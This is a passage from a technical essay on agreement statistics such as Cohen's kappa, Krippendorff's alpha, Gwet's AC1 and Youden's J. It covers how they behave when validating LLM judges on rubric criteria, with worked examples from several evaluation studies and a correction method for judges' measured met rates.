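| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could describe a single example consistently. In that example, two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch call the divisions between labels "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They did not test whether "substantial"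 agreement is enough for any particular use.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. In a 1980 textbook, he treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as grounds for tentative conclusions only. Carletta brought these cut-offs into computational linguistics in a 1996 paper, and they became a standard target there. Artstein and Poesio note that the 1980 text was very cautious about the 0.67 boundary, and that by 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, Statistics How To quotes him as writing in 2004 that it is "customary" to require 0.8.

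So the two conventions rest on convenience and custom, and they conflict. Judge A's 0.54 is "moderate" by one and too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's. Krippendorff's limits were also meant for deciding whether human-coded data could support research findings. Neither set of cut-offs came from studying what happens when a judge with a given kappa scores a benchmark or supplies a training reward.

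Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta showing that a classifier trained on human labels can learn well from labels with low agreement if the errors are random, but can learn the wrong thing from labels with high agreement if the errors follow a pattern. A coefficient that counts disagreements cannot distinguish random errors from patterned ones. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts is a different procedure, but these results are a reason to doubt that any single cut-off could certify a judge for training.

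Sampling error is another problem, so an interval is more informative than a label. In the newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, and they estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.8.

### Two rubric studies that report kappa

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts for testing how well judges decide whether responses follow instructions. Models produced the reference labels. Four judge models marked each response against its full list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four judges then marked the disputed criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set (2,034 verdicts). OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the four judges'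 reasons on the remaining criteria, and those on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed became the hard set (1,452 verdicts).

To check the labels, two people independently marked a random sample of 160 and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched the models' on 85.0% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.702. Solving the kappa formula for pₑ gives an expected agreement of about 0.50, the level for evenly split labels. At that level, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. Judge B has nearly the same accuracy, 0.855, but its kappa is only 0.48 because its expected agreement is 0.72.

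The human check also limits how finely the benchmark can rank judges. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest macro-F1 at 0.795, followed by o3 at 0.791. People disagreed with about 15% of the labels in the sample, so a gap of 0.004 is too small to interpret, and o3 also helped decide the labels. The results are more informative for GPT-4o, which scores 0.821 on the easy set and 0.497 on the hard set, about the level of guessing.

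*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no criteria, each describing a fault, such as validating a delusion or failing to suggest professional help. Four models each answered 16 messages, giving 64 responses and 448 verdicts. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected far more "no" verdicts than "yes" and considered kappa robust to such imbalance. That view is common, but statisticians dispute it.

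| Rater | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 before they settled their disagreements. The paper describes this agreement as "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another, which shows how little the labels mean near a boundary. Neither rater had clinical training, so their consensus reflects a careful reading of the clinical criteria and may differ from psychiatrists' judgments.

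Agreement varies widely between criteria. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote's agreement with the consensus was only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion. These values are imprecise, with 64 responses per criterion, but the second criterion is clearly harder to apply. An overall kappa of 0.75 is therefore not good evidence that the judge is reliable on that criterion.

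### Agreement among judges and agreement with experts

Judges' verdicts cost much less than expert labels, but alpha among several judges measures how much they agree with each other, not whether they are right. Five copies of judge A, run without randomness, would have an alpha of 1, and each would still credit 40 of the 100 criteria that the expert marked unmet.

Low agreement among judges is more informative than high agreement, because two judges can agree by making the same mistake. When they give different verdicts on a binary criterion, exactly one of them matches the expert. If they disagree on 20% of the verdicts, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%.

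Han and Kim tested whether raising agreement among judges also brings their judgments closer to human judgments. Their method uses no human labels. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits a rubric into separate clauses, and five judges apply them to a small development sample. The editor then rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest, to test whether choosing the disputed ones matters.

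The five judges then scored new cases from three datasets that already had human labels. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and USR contains conversational replies rated on six qualities. The third dataset, the HealthBench sample, has binary criteria. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, although they recorded them in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry. They decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

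| Dataset | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Changes are for the edited rubric relative to the original, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is macro-F1 for HealthBench. For the other two, it is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly judges and people order the items.

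On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The choice of clauses clearly affected alpha, which was 0.074 higher after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones. However, rewriting random clauses gave slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets. None of those three differences was statistically significant, but they don't support using alpha among judges as a substitute for expert labels.

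Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor cannot know which reading of an ambiguous clause the human raters had in mind. It may choose a different one, and the judges then agree with each other on the wrong reading.

The evidence for binary criteria is weaker. Macro-F1 on HealthBench fell by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests (p = 0.155). The editor had rewritten only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the cases, so even a useful rewrite would have barely changed the overall figures. The study's clear result comes from SummEval's five-point ratings, and three of the five judges were Claude models, the same family as the editor.

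In a preliminary check, one binary criterion required that a response not ask the user for more information. The test response consisted entirely of follow-up questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked the criterion "met". Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response broke the rule, which contradicted its own verdict. Krippendorff's alpha, when computed among judges, counts these two wrong verdicts as agreement.

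Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

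## Why kappa can be low when most criteria are met

A judge can agree with an expert on more than 90% of verdicts and still have a kappa of zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to such cases in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1990 and described two paradoxes. Shankar and Bangdiwala later explored these paradoxes with a series of example tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014).

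- Kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when both raters put most items in the same category.
- At the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the categories at different rates than when their rates match.

The low kappa despite high agreement is often called the prevalence paradox. It matters for rubrics because strong models meet most criteria.

Judges that make the same number of mistakes can have different kappas if their met rates differ. For example, an expert marks 80 of 100 criteria "met", and three judges each make 20 mistakes. The first judge rejects 10 met criteria and credits 10 unmet ones, so its met rate is 80%, the same as the expert's, and its kappa is 0.38. The second rejects 20 met criteria and credits no unmet ones. Its met rate is only 60%, but its kappa is 0.55 because it caught all 20 unmet criteria, while the first judge caught 10.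 The third credits all 20 unmet criteria and rejects no met ones, so it answers "met" every time and its kappa is 0.

### Kappa as a function of the met rate

Let m be the expert's met rate, q the judge's met rate, and J the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (Youden's J). If the two raters' verdicts were independent, both would say "met" on a share mq of the criteria. The actual share is m × TPR. Since q = m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR, the excess over chance is

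m × TPR − mq = m(TPR − q) = m(1 − m)J

The true negatives exceed their chance level by the same amount, because when both raters' totals are fixed, each extra shared "met" means one more shared "not met". Observed agreement therefore exceeds expected agreement by 2m(1 − m)J.

Kappa divides this excess by 1 − pₑ, the disagreement expected by chance:

kappa = 2m(1 − m)J ÷ [m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q]

The term m(1 − m) is 0.25 when half the criteria are met, 0.09 at a met rate of 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The denominator shrinks too, but usually more slowly. The next table applies the formula to judges A and B and to a new judge that is right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones, so its accuracy is 0.90 at every met rate.

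| Met rate | Accuracy, new judge | Kappa, new judge | Kappa, judge A | Kappa, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The new judge reads equally well in every row, yet its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Judge A's kappa rises at first and is no lower at 90% than it was at 50%, give or take 0.01. Rearranging the formula shows why:

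1/kappa − 1 = [(1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − m) + FPR ÷ m] ÷ 2J

Kappa falls as the right-hand side grows. As the met rate m rises, the term for wrongly rejected criteria grows because its divisor, 1 − m, approaches zero, while the term for wrongly credited criteria shrinks slightly. Judge A rejects only 5% of met criteria but credits 40% of unmet ones, so its kappa rises with the met rate until it peaks at 0.60, at a met rate of about 74%. Beyond that, the growth in the first term outweighs the fall in the second. In general, kappa peaks where m ÷ (1 − m) equals the square root of FPR ÷ (1 − TPR). The peak is at a met rate of 50% only if the judge has equal error rates on met and unmet criteria.

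Which judge has the higher kappa also depends on the met rate. B's is higher below a met rate of about 84%, and A's is higher above it. Researchers comparing the two by kappa would therefore prefer A if they used easy rubrics and B if they used hard ones, even though neither judge had changed.

Statisticians usually present the paradox with equal error rates. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that each of two raters is equally good at recognising both categories. Observed agreement then doesn't depend on prevalence, and for competent raters kappa is highest at 50% prevalence and falls to zero at either extreme. The assumption simplifies the algebra but leaves out cases like judge A. At very high met rates, kappa falls for every judge except one that never rejects a met criterion.

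### Chemistry answers with the same accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their rubric toolkit on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. Human graders had marked each answer on a list of binary criteria, 27 in all. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw five graded examples. On each of three criteria, it agreed with the graders on 27 of 29 test answers (93.1%), but the kappas for those criteria differed widely.

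| Criterion | Met rate, full dataset | Accuracy | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is right about half-filled orbitals in valence bond theory | 51.7% | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.613 to 1.000 |
| Mentions a fixed mass of one element | 89.3% | 93.1% | 0.473 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| Says that elements combine to form compounds | 88.3% | 93.1% | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.000 |

With only two disagreements, the accuracy and kappa nearly determine the table. For the orbitals criterion, one rater must have said "met" 18 times and the other 20 times, or else 9 and 11 times. Both categories were common, so expected agreement was only 0.55 and observed agreement could be much higher.

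For the fixed-mass criterion, the kappa of 0.473 is consistent with a sample of 29 answers in which three did not meet the criterion and the judge caught one but credited the other two. Expected agreement was 0.87. A table with one unmet answer and two wrongly rejected ones would give the same kappa, but three unmet answers is what we would expect from the full dataset. If the judge had also credited the one unmet answer it caught, kappa would have been zero.

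On the compounds criterion, the judge seems to have answered "met" all 29 times, including for two answers that did not meet it. If so, its expected agreement was 27/29, the same as its observed agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a judge could reach 93% on such a criterion by always answering "met".

The interval for that criterion runs from 0.000 to 0.000 because the judge gave every answer the same verdict. The interval is calculated by recomputing kappa on random resamples of the answers, and a judge with constant verdicts has a kappa of 0 in every resample where the graders' labels vary. The narrow interval is therefore not evidence of precision. Only two answers were unmet, which is too few to establish much about how well the judge recognises unmet answers. A later section considers how many would be enough.

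Some low kappas in the same data occurred because the judge often disagreed with the graders. On a criterion about whole numbers implying indivisible units, the judge matched the graders on only 58.6% of answers, with a kappa of 0.03. On a criterion for partially explaining the link between potential energy and ionization energy, it matched them on 15.6%, with a kappa of −0.39, because it kept giving credit that the graders had withheld. The prevalence paradox can explain a low kappa only when accuracy is high, and accuracy was poor on both criteria.

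Kappa can also be about the same for an easy question and a hard one. In a separate run, the judge's accuracy was 86.2% on the question with the highest met rates and 73.7% on a question about light absorption, but the kappas were 0.489 and 0.492.

### Positive and negative agreement

In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed replacing the single coefficient with two, positive agreement and negative agreement, which are the same as the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article in a BMJ journal, also recommends them as the most informative summary of a 2×2 table for a clinician.

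Reporting positive and negative agreement separately makes the chemistry results much easier to read, because it shows that the judge's trouble is with unmet answers. Positive agreement is about 0.96 for both the fixed-mass and the compounds criteria, but negative agreement is 0.50 for one and 0 for the other. For the orbitals criterion, both figures are at least 0.90.

Negative agreement also explains much of the prevalence paradox. Suppose the true positives increase without limit while the other three cells of the table stay the same. Kappa then approaches

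2TN ÷ (2TN + FP + FN)

which is negative agreement. When nearly all criteria are met, kappa is therefore close to a measure of agreement on the unmet ones alone. For the judge that is right 90% of the time, negative agreement is 0.64, 0.47 and 0.15 at met rates of 90%, 95% and 99%, and its kappa is 0.59, 0.43 and 0.14. Accuracy at those met rates is mostly about the met criteria. The two statistics come apart because they describe different verdicts.

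Reporting both positive and negative agreement shows where the disagreement is and keeps readers from mistaking a judge like C for a good one. The met rate still influences the results, since negative agreement falls along with kappa.

### The adjusted kappa

Other statisticians tried to correct kappa itself. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa in 1993, usually abbreviated to PABAK. They defined a prevalence index, PI, which is the share of true positives minus the share of true negatives, and a bias index, BI, which is the difference between the two raters' met rates. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, a comparison of agreement coefficients, gives kappa in terms of the two:

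kappa = (2pₒ − 1 − PI² + BI²) ÷ (1 − PI² + BI²)

Both paradoxes appear here because, unless agreement is perfect, a larger prevalence index (PI) lowers kappa and a larger difference between the raters' met rates (the bias index, BI) raises it. For judge A, PI is 0.795 and BI is 0.005, which gives a kappa of 0.54, as before. For judge B, PI is 0.675 and BI is 0.125, which gives a kappa of 0.48.

The adjusted kappa sets both indices to zero:

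adjusted kappa = 2pₒ − 1

This is the kappa the raters would have if their accuracy stayed the same and both verdicts were equally common. It is raw accuracy on a different scale, so it has all of raw accuracy's faults. Judge C scores 0.80 and judge B scores 0.71.

Statisticians have reinvented this adjusted coefficient several times. Xie traces it to a 1954 paper by Bennett and two co-authors, and credits Krippendorff with noticing that at least five later proposals were the same coefficient. Krippendorff objects that its chance correction ignores how common the categories are in the data. Byrt and colleagues themselves recommended giving the prevalence and bias indices whenever kappa is reported. That advice is more useful than the coefficient, because a reader can work out the shares in all four cells of the table from kappa and the two indices. If the bias index is given without its sign,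 however, the reader can't tell which rater said "met" more often.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet argues that kappa and Scott's pi overestimate chance agreement when one category dominates, and proposes a coefficient called AC1. In one example, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both say "positive" for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say "negative". They agree 94.4% of the time, but pi is −0.03 and kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers this counterintuitive because raters who agree this often should count as reliable.

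Gwet derives AC1 from a model in which a rater either knows the right category or guesses. In this model, two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. Gwet treats a guess as a coin toss, so the raters agree half the time whenever at least one of them is guessing.

The model also needs an estimate of how often someone guesses, which Gwet takes from the spread of the verdicts. If π is the average of the two raters' met rates, the estimate is 4π(1 − π). That is 1 when half the verdicts are "met" and 0 when all the verdicts are the same. Multiplying by one half gives the expected agreement:

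pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

In Gwet's example, π is 0.972, so pₑ is 0.05 and AC1 is 0.94. For judge A, π is 0.8975, so pₑ is 0.184 and AC1 is 0.731 ÷ 0.816, or 0.90.

The 0.184 has appeared before. It was the *disagreement* that Scott's pi expects between judge A and the expert, and AC1 uses it as the expected agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, draw attention to this reversal. At a fixed accuracy, AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa falls. Xie's version of the formula makes the contrast plain, because PI² now has a plus sign:

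AC1 = (2pₒ − 1 + PI²) ÷ (1 + PI²)

AC1's formula estimates that raters guess less when their verdicts are lopsided, but a judge with no skill can also produce lopsided verdicts. For judge C, π is 0.95, so expected chance agreement is only 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. The next table also includes a judge that says "met" at random 90% of the time.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Random, 90% "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
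| Raw accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive agreement | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Negative agreement | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Bangdiwala's statistic | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

By AC1, judge C is almost as good as judge A and much better than judge B. The random judge scores 0.78, just below B, which catches 90% of the unmet criteria. Gwet's coin-toss assumption doesn't fit such a judge, since it guesses "met" nine times out of ten. (Gwet concedes that guesses may not always be evenly split.)

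Ren's midwifery data show the same problem with real judges and a lower met rate of 77%. AC1, calculated from the published error rates, is about 0.71 for the baseline that always answers "met", which is higher than for gpt-oss-120b (0.68), gpt-5-mini (0.64) and gpt-5 (0.52). The baseline ranks below all five models on kappa.

The last row of the table shows the alternative that Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, which Bangdiwala introduced in the 1980s. It divides TP² + TN² by the sum, over the two categories, of the product of the raters' totals. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's comparison, it was the least affected by either paradox. But they were looking for a coefficient that stays close to observed agreement when one category dominates, and any such coefficient will give judge C a high score. In the running example, judges A and C both score 0.90.

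### Artefact or warning

AC1's supporters see a low kappa at a high met rate as an artefact of the formula. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) take this view in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, which studies whether language models can judge if a document is relevant to a search query. Only 27% of the documents in one of their datasets were relevant, and 15% in the other. They grouped similar query-document pairs into clusters and measured agreement between models and people within each cluster. Many clusters contained almost only irrelevant documents. In those clusters, they write, kappa "collapses under class imbalance". AC1 still varied between clusters, so they made it their main measure.

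Their difficulty is real, because a kappa near zero in a cluster where almost all the labels are the same gives little indication of whether the model made two mistakes or ten. But accuracy would also have shown the number of mistakes, and AC1 depends on the label mix too. For the judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, AC1 is 0.80 when the labels are evenly split and 0.89 when 99% are the same. The label mix could therefore explain some of the variation between clusters, but not a gap as large as the one in their strictest test, which ran from above 0.8 to below 0.2.

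Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 randomized medical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 48 trials (84.2%), and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.04, which they attribute to the paradox.

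The counts in Zec and colleagues' paper allow a different reading. One evaluator chose "community" for four trials, another for six and the third for none. The evaluators disagreed on nine trials, so two of them can both have chosen "community" for only one trial, and in the other eight only one evaluator chose it. A kappa of 0.04 describes this fairly, whereas an AC1 of 0.88 obscures it. On another question, the type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs apart, and a low kappa should reflect that kind of problem.

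Xie, who prefers AC1, reports two arguments in defense of kappa. Vach argued in 2005 that kappa is supposed to depend on how often the raters use each category, because this helps in interpreting an agreement rate. Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda argued that a kappa of zero means either that the raters cannot tell the cases apart or that the cases hardly differ, and that this is "not a flaw". Xie finds this hard to accept when qualified professionals agree on 90% of cases. But Xie's objection depends on the raters being qualified, which is what the statistic is meant to test when the judge is a language model.

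There is also a practical argument for letting kappa depend on prevalence. When researchers misclassify people, the measured association between, say, an exposure and a disease becomes weaker than the true one. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, a 1988 epidemiology paper, concludes that in some circumstances kappa indicates how far the measured association can be trusted. The same error rates weaken the association by different amounts depending on prevalence, so on this view kappa should vary too.

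Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026, *EJAI*) built a system that answers residents' questions about proposed data centers. They used GPT-4o and a stricter model, GPT-6-Astra, to judge whether its answers covered each part of a question and whether its sources supported each factual claim. Two people checked every item in a sample.

| | People with each other | GPT-4o with people | GPT-6-Astra with people |
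|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: raw agreement | 88.4% | 91.9% | 84.9% |
| Coverage: AC1 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Coverage: kappa | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Support for claims: raw agreement | 88.6% | 90.0% | 85.1% |
| Support for claims: AC1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support for claims: kappa | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o marked every sampled part of a question as covered, as judge C would have. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues consider a judge reliable if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. GPT-4o easily passes that test on raw agreement and on AC1, where its 0.91 is higher than the human figure. In the full benchmark, it reported 100% coverage, while GPT-6-Astra reported 91.7%. To their credit, Pačes-Wiles and colleagues also report kappa and explain why it is zero. A paper that followed the advice to use only AC1 would have presented the 0.91 as strong evidence for the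 judge.

The zero means that the sample contains no evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a gap. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o cannot, because the sample is small (43 items) and nearly everything in it may really have been covered. AC1 and kappa rank the two models in opposite orders on support for claims. GPT-4o objected to 3.8% of the claims, people to 9.5% and GPT-6-Astra to 13.5%.

A few verdicts can greatly change a chance-corrected coefficient. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict on a response after it has been translated. One of their yes-or-no criteria was whether the response refused the request. Almost none of the responses to 300 requests in areas such as financial advice did. Three judges were consistent across six languages on more than 99.7% of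 comparisons, but their Krippendorff's alpha values differed widely.

| Judge | Consistency across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 |
| Command A | 99.89% | 0.00 |

One stray "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce Command A's figures. Without that "yes", alpha would have been undefined, as it was for GPT-4o mini, which gave the same answer every time. Gemini could reach an alpha of 0.86 only if it identified the same few refusals in most of the languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that when raw agreement is high but alpha is low, the agreement reflects how common one label is rather than the judge's reliability. That seems right for Command A, but a single verdict doesn't show that it is unreliable either.

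Reporting AC1 and reading it as if it were kappa doesn't settle the dispute either. Vach and Gerke warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, and a review of methods for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, repeats the warning. Judge C illustrates the problem, since its AC1 of 0.89 would count as "almost perfect" under those labels.

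Kappa doesn't measure sample size, so a low kappa doesn't show that the sample contained too few unmet criteria to test the judge, though it is sometimes read that way. The chemistry answers did contain too few, but kappa can also be low on a very large sample. At a met rate of 99%, the judge that is right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.14 even on a million verdicts. Those would include 10,000 verdicts on unmet criteria, enough to measure its 90% accuracy on them very precisely.

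The kappa of 0.14 describes the judge's performance on that mix of criteria. In every 1,000 verdicts, the judge would reject 9 of the 10 unmet criteria and 99 of the 990 met ones, so 92% of its rejections would be wrong. That matters to anyone who plans to use the judge on similar answers. If the same judge assessed a weaker model whose answers met only half the criteria, 90% of its rejections would be right and its kappa would be 0.80.

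## Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

When 90% of the criteria are met, raw accuracy gives the TPR nine times the weight of the TNR. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight at any met rate:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

It is closely related to Youden's J, which appeared in the formula for kappa. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = TPR − FPR

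Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges in the same order. A judge that guesses, or that always gives the same answer, has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A perfect judge scores 1 on both. J is negative for a judge that credits unmet criteria more often than met ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.915 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.947 |
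| Cohen's kappa | 0.538 | 0.482 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Judge A has higher accuracy, F1 and kappa than judge B, but B has higher J and balanced accuracy. These two statistics weight TPR and TNR equally, and B's advantage in TNR is larger than its disadvantage in TPR.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) explain J using the example of students who cheat on a yes-or-no exam. Each student copies some of the correct answers and guesses the rest. J equals the fraction copied, regardless of how often "yes" is correct or how often the student guesses "yes". In these terms, judge A behaves like someone who knows the expert's verdict on 55% of the criteria and guesses "met" on 89% of the others. Judge B behaves like someone who knows 75% and guesses "met"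 on 40% of the others.

Ren's midwifery judges change places too.

| Judge in Ren's comparison | Kappa | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Nemotron-253B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| gpt-5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The strictest of the five models, gpt-5, had the lowest accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa, but it tied with gpt-oss-120b, the judge Ren chose, for the highest J.

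### How a judge distorts a met rate

Collot and colleagues argue that J is the right statistic for choosing a judge that will compare models. Suppose a model's responses truly meet a share x of the criteria. The judge credits a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the met rate it measures is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

The measured met rate is a linear function of the true met rate with slope J, so the difference between two models' measured rates is J times the difference between their true rates.

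| | True met rate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 89.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Difference | 10 points | 5.5 points | 7.5 points | 0 |

Rubric scores shrink in the same way if the judge's error rates are the same on every criterion. Penalties change the starting point of the line, but its slope is still J. (The same factor appears in the theory of training on noisy rewards.)

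Judge A estimates the stronger model's met rate almost exactly, at 89.5%, while judge B's estimate is 12.5 points too low. A is accurate here only because the model's true met rate happens to be close to 89%. At that rate, which equals FPR ÷ (1 − J), the criteria A wrongly credits and those it wrongly rejects cancel out. A overestimates models with lower met rates and underestimates those with higher ones. B's errors cancel out at 40%, so it underestimates most strong models. Someone who wants to know how good a single model is might reasonably prefer A's raw figure here, even though B preserves more of the difference between models.

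With unlimited verdicts, any judge with a positive J and stable error rates would rank the models correctly, however much it shrank the differences between them. In a finite sample, a small slope matters because chance can hide a small difference. But the amount of chance variation also depends on the judge, and J doesn't account for this. B's measured rates are closer to 50%, where a proportion varies most from sample to sample.

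Assuming independent verdicts, the 10-point gap in the table would reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 290 verdicts per model from judge A, 262 from judge B, or 96 expert labels. B's advantage is much smaller than the J values of 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B suggest. For two models with true met rates of 95% and 97%, A is more efficient, needing about 4,200 verdicts per model to B's 5,000. J therefore only partly determines how well a judge compares models, and at very high met rates the less efficient judge can have the higher J.

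### Correcting the measured rate

A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can run the line backwards:

x = (y − FPR) ÷ J

Judge B's 77.5% becomes (0.775 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 0.90, the true value. Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and give a formula for its uncertainty:

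variance of x ≈ [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀ + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of verdicts without expert labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of unmet and met criteria in the labelled sample. The judge can supply as many verdicts as the budget allows, which can make the first term negligible. The other two terms depend on the number of expert labels, and dividing by J² magnifies them when J is small.

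The corrected met rate can be less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. With 1,000 expert labels, 90% of them "met", and unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for both judge A and judge B, compared with about 0.9 for the labels alone. Lee and colleagues' condition implies that, when the TPR and TNR are equal, J must exceed about 0.71 before the corrected judge can ever do better than the labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, passed the corresponding test. GPT-4.1-mini passed it on an easier benchmark.

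Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's met rate on the new responses and adds the expert's met rate minus the judge's in the labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the one from inverting the line. But the labelled sample must resemble the new responses. In the running example, judge B's met rate is 12.5 points below the expert's. For a weaker model that truly meets 50% of the criteria, B's met rate would be 47.5%, and adding 12.5 points would give 60%. Inverting the line gives the correct 50%, because it needs only the TPR and TNR to stay the same.

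### When the error rates change between models

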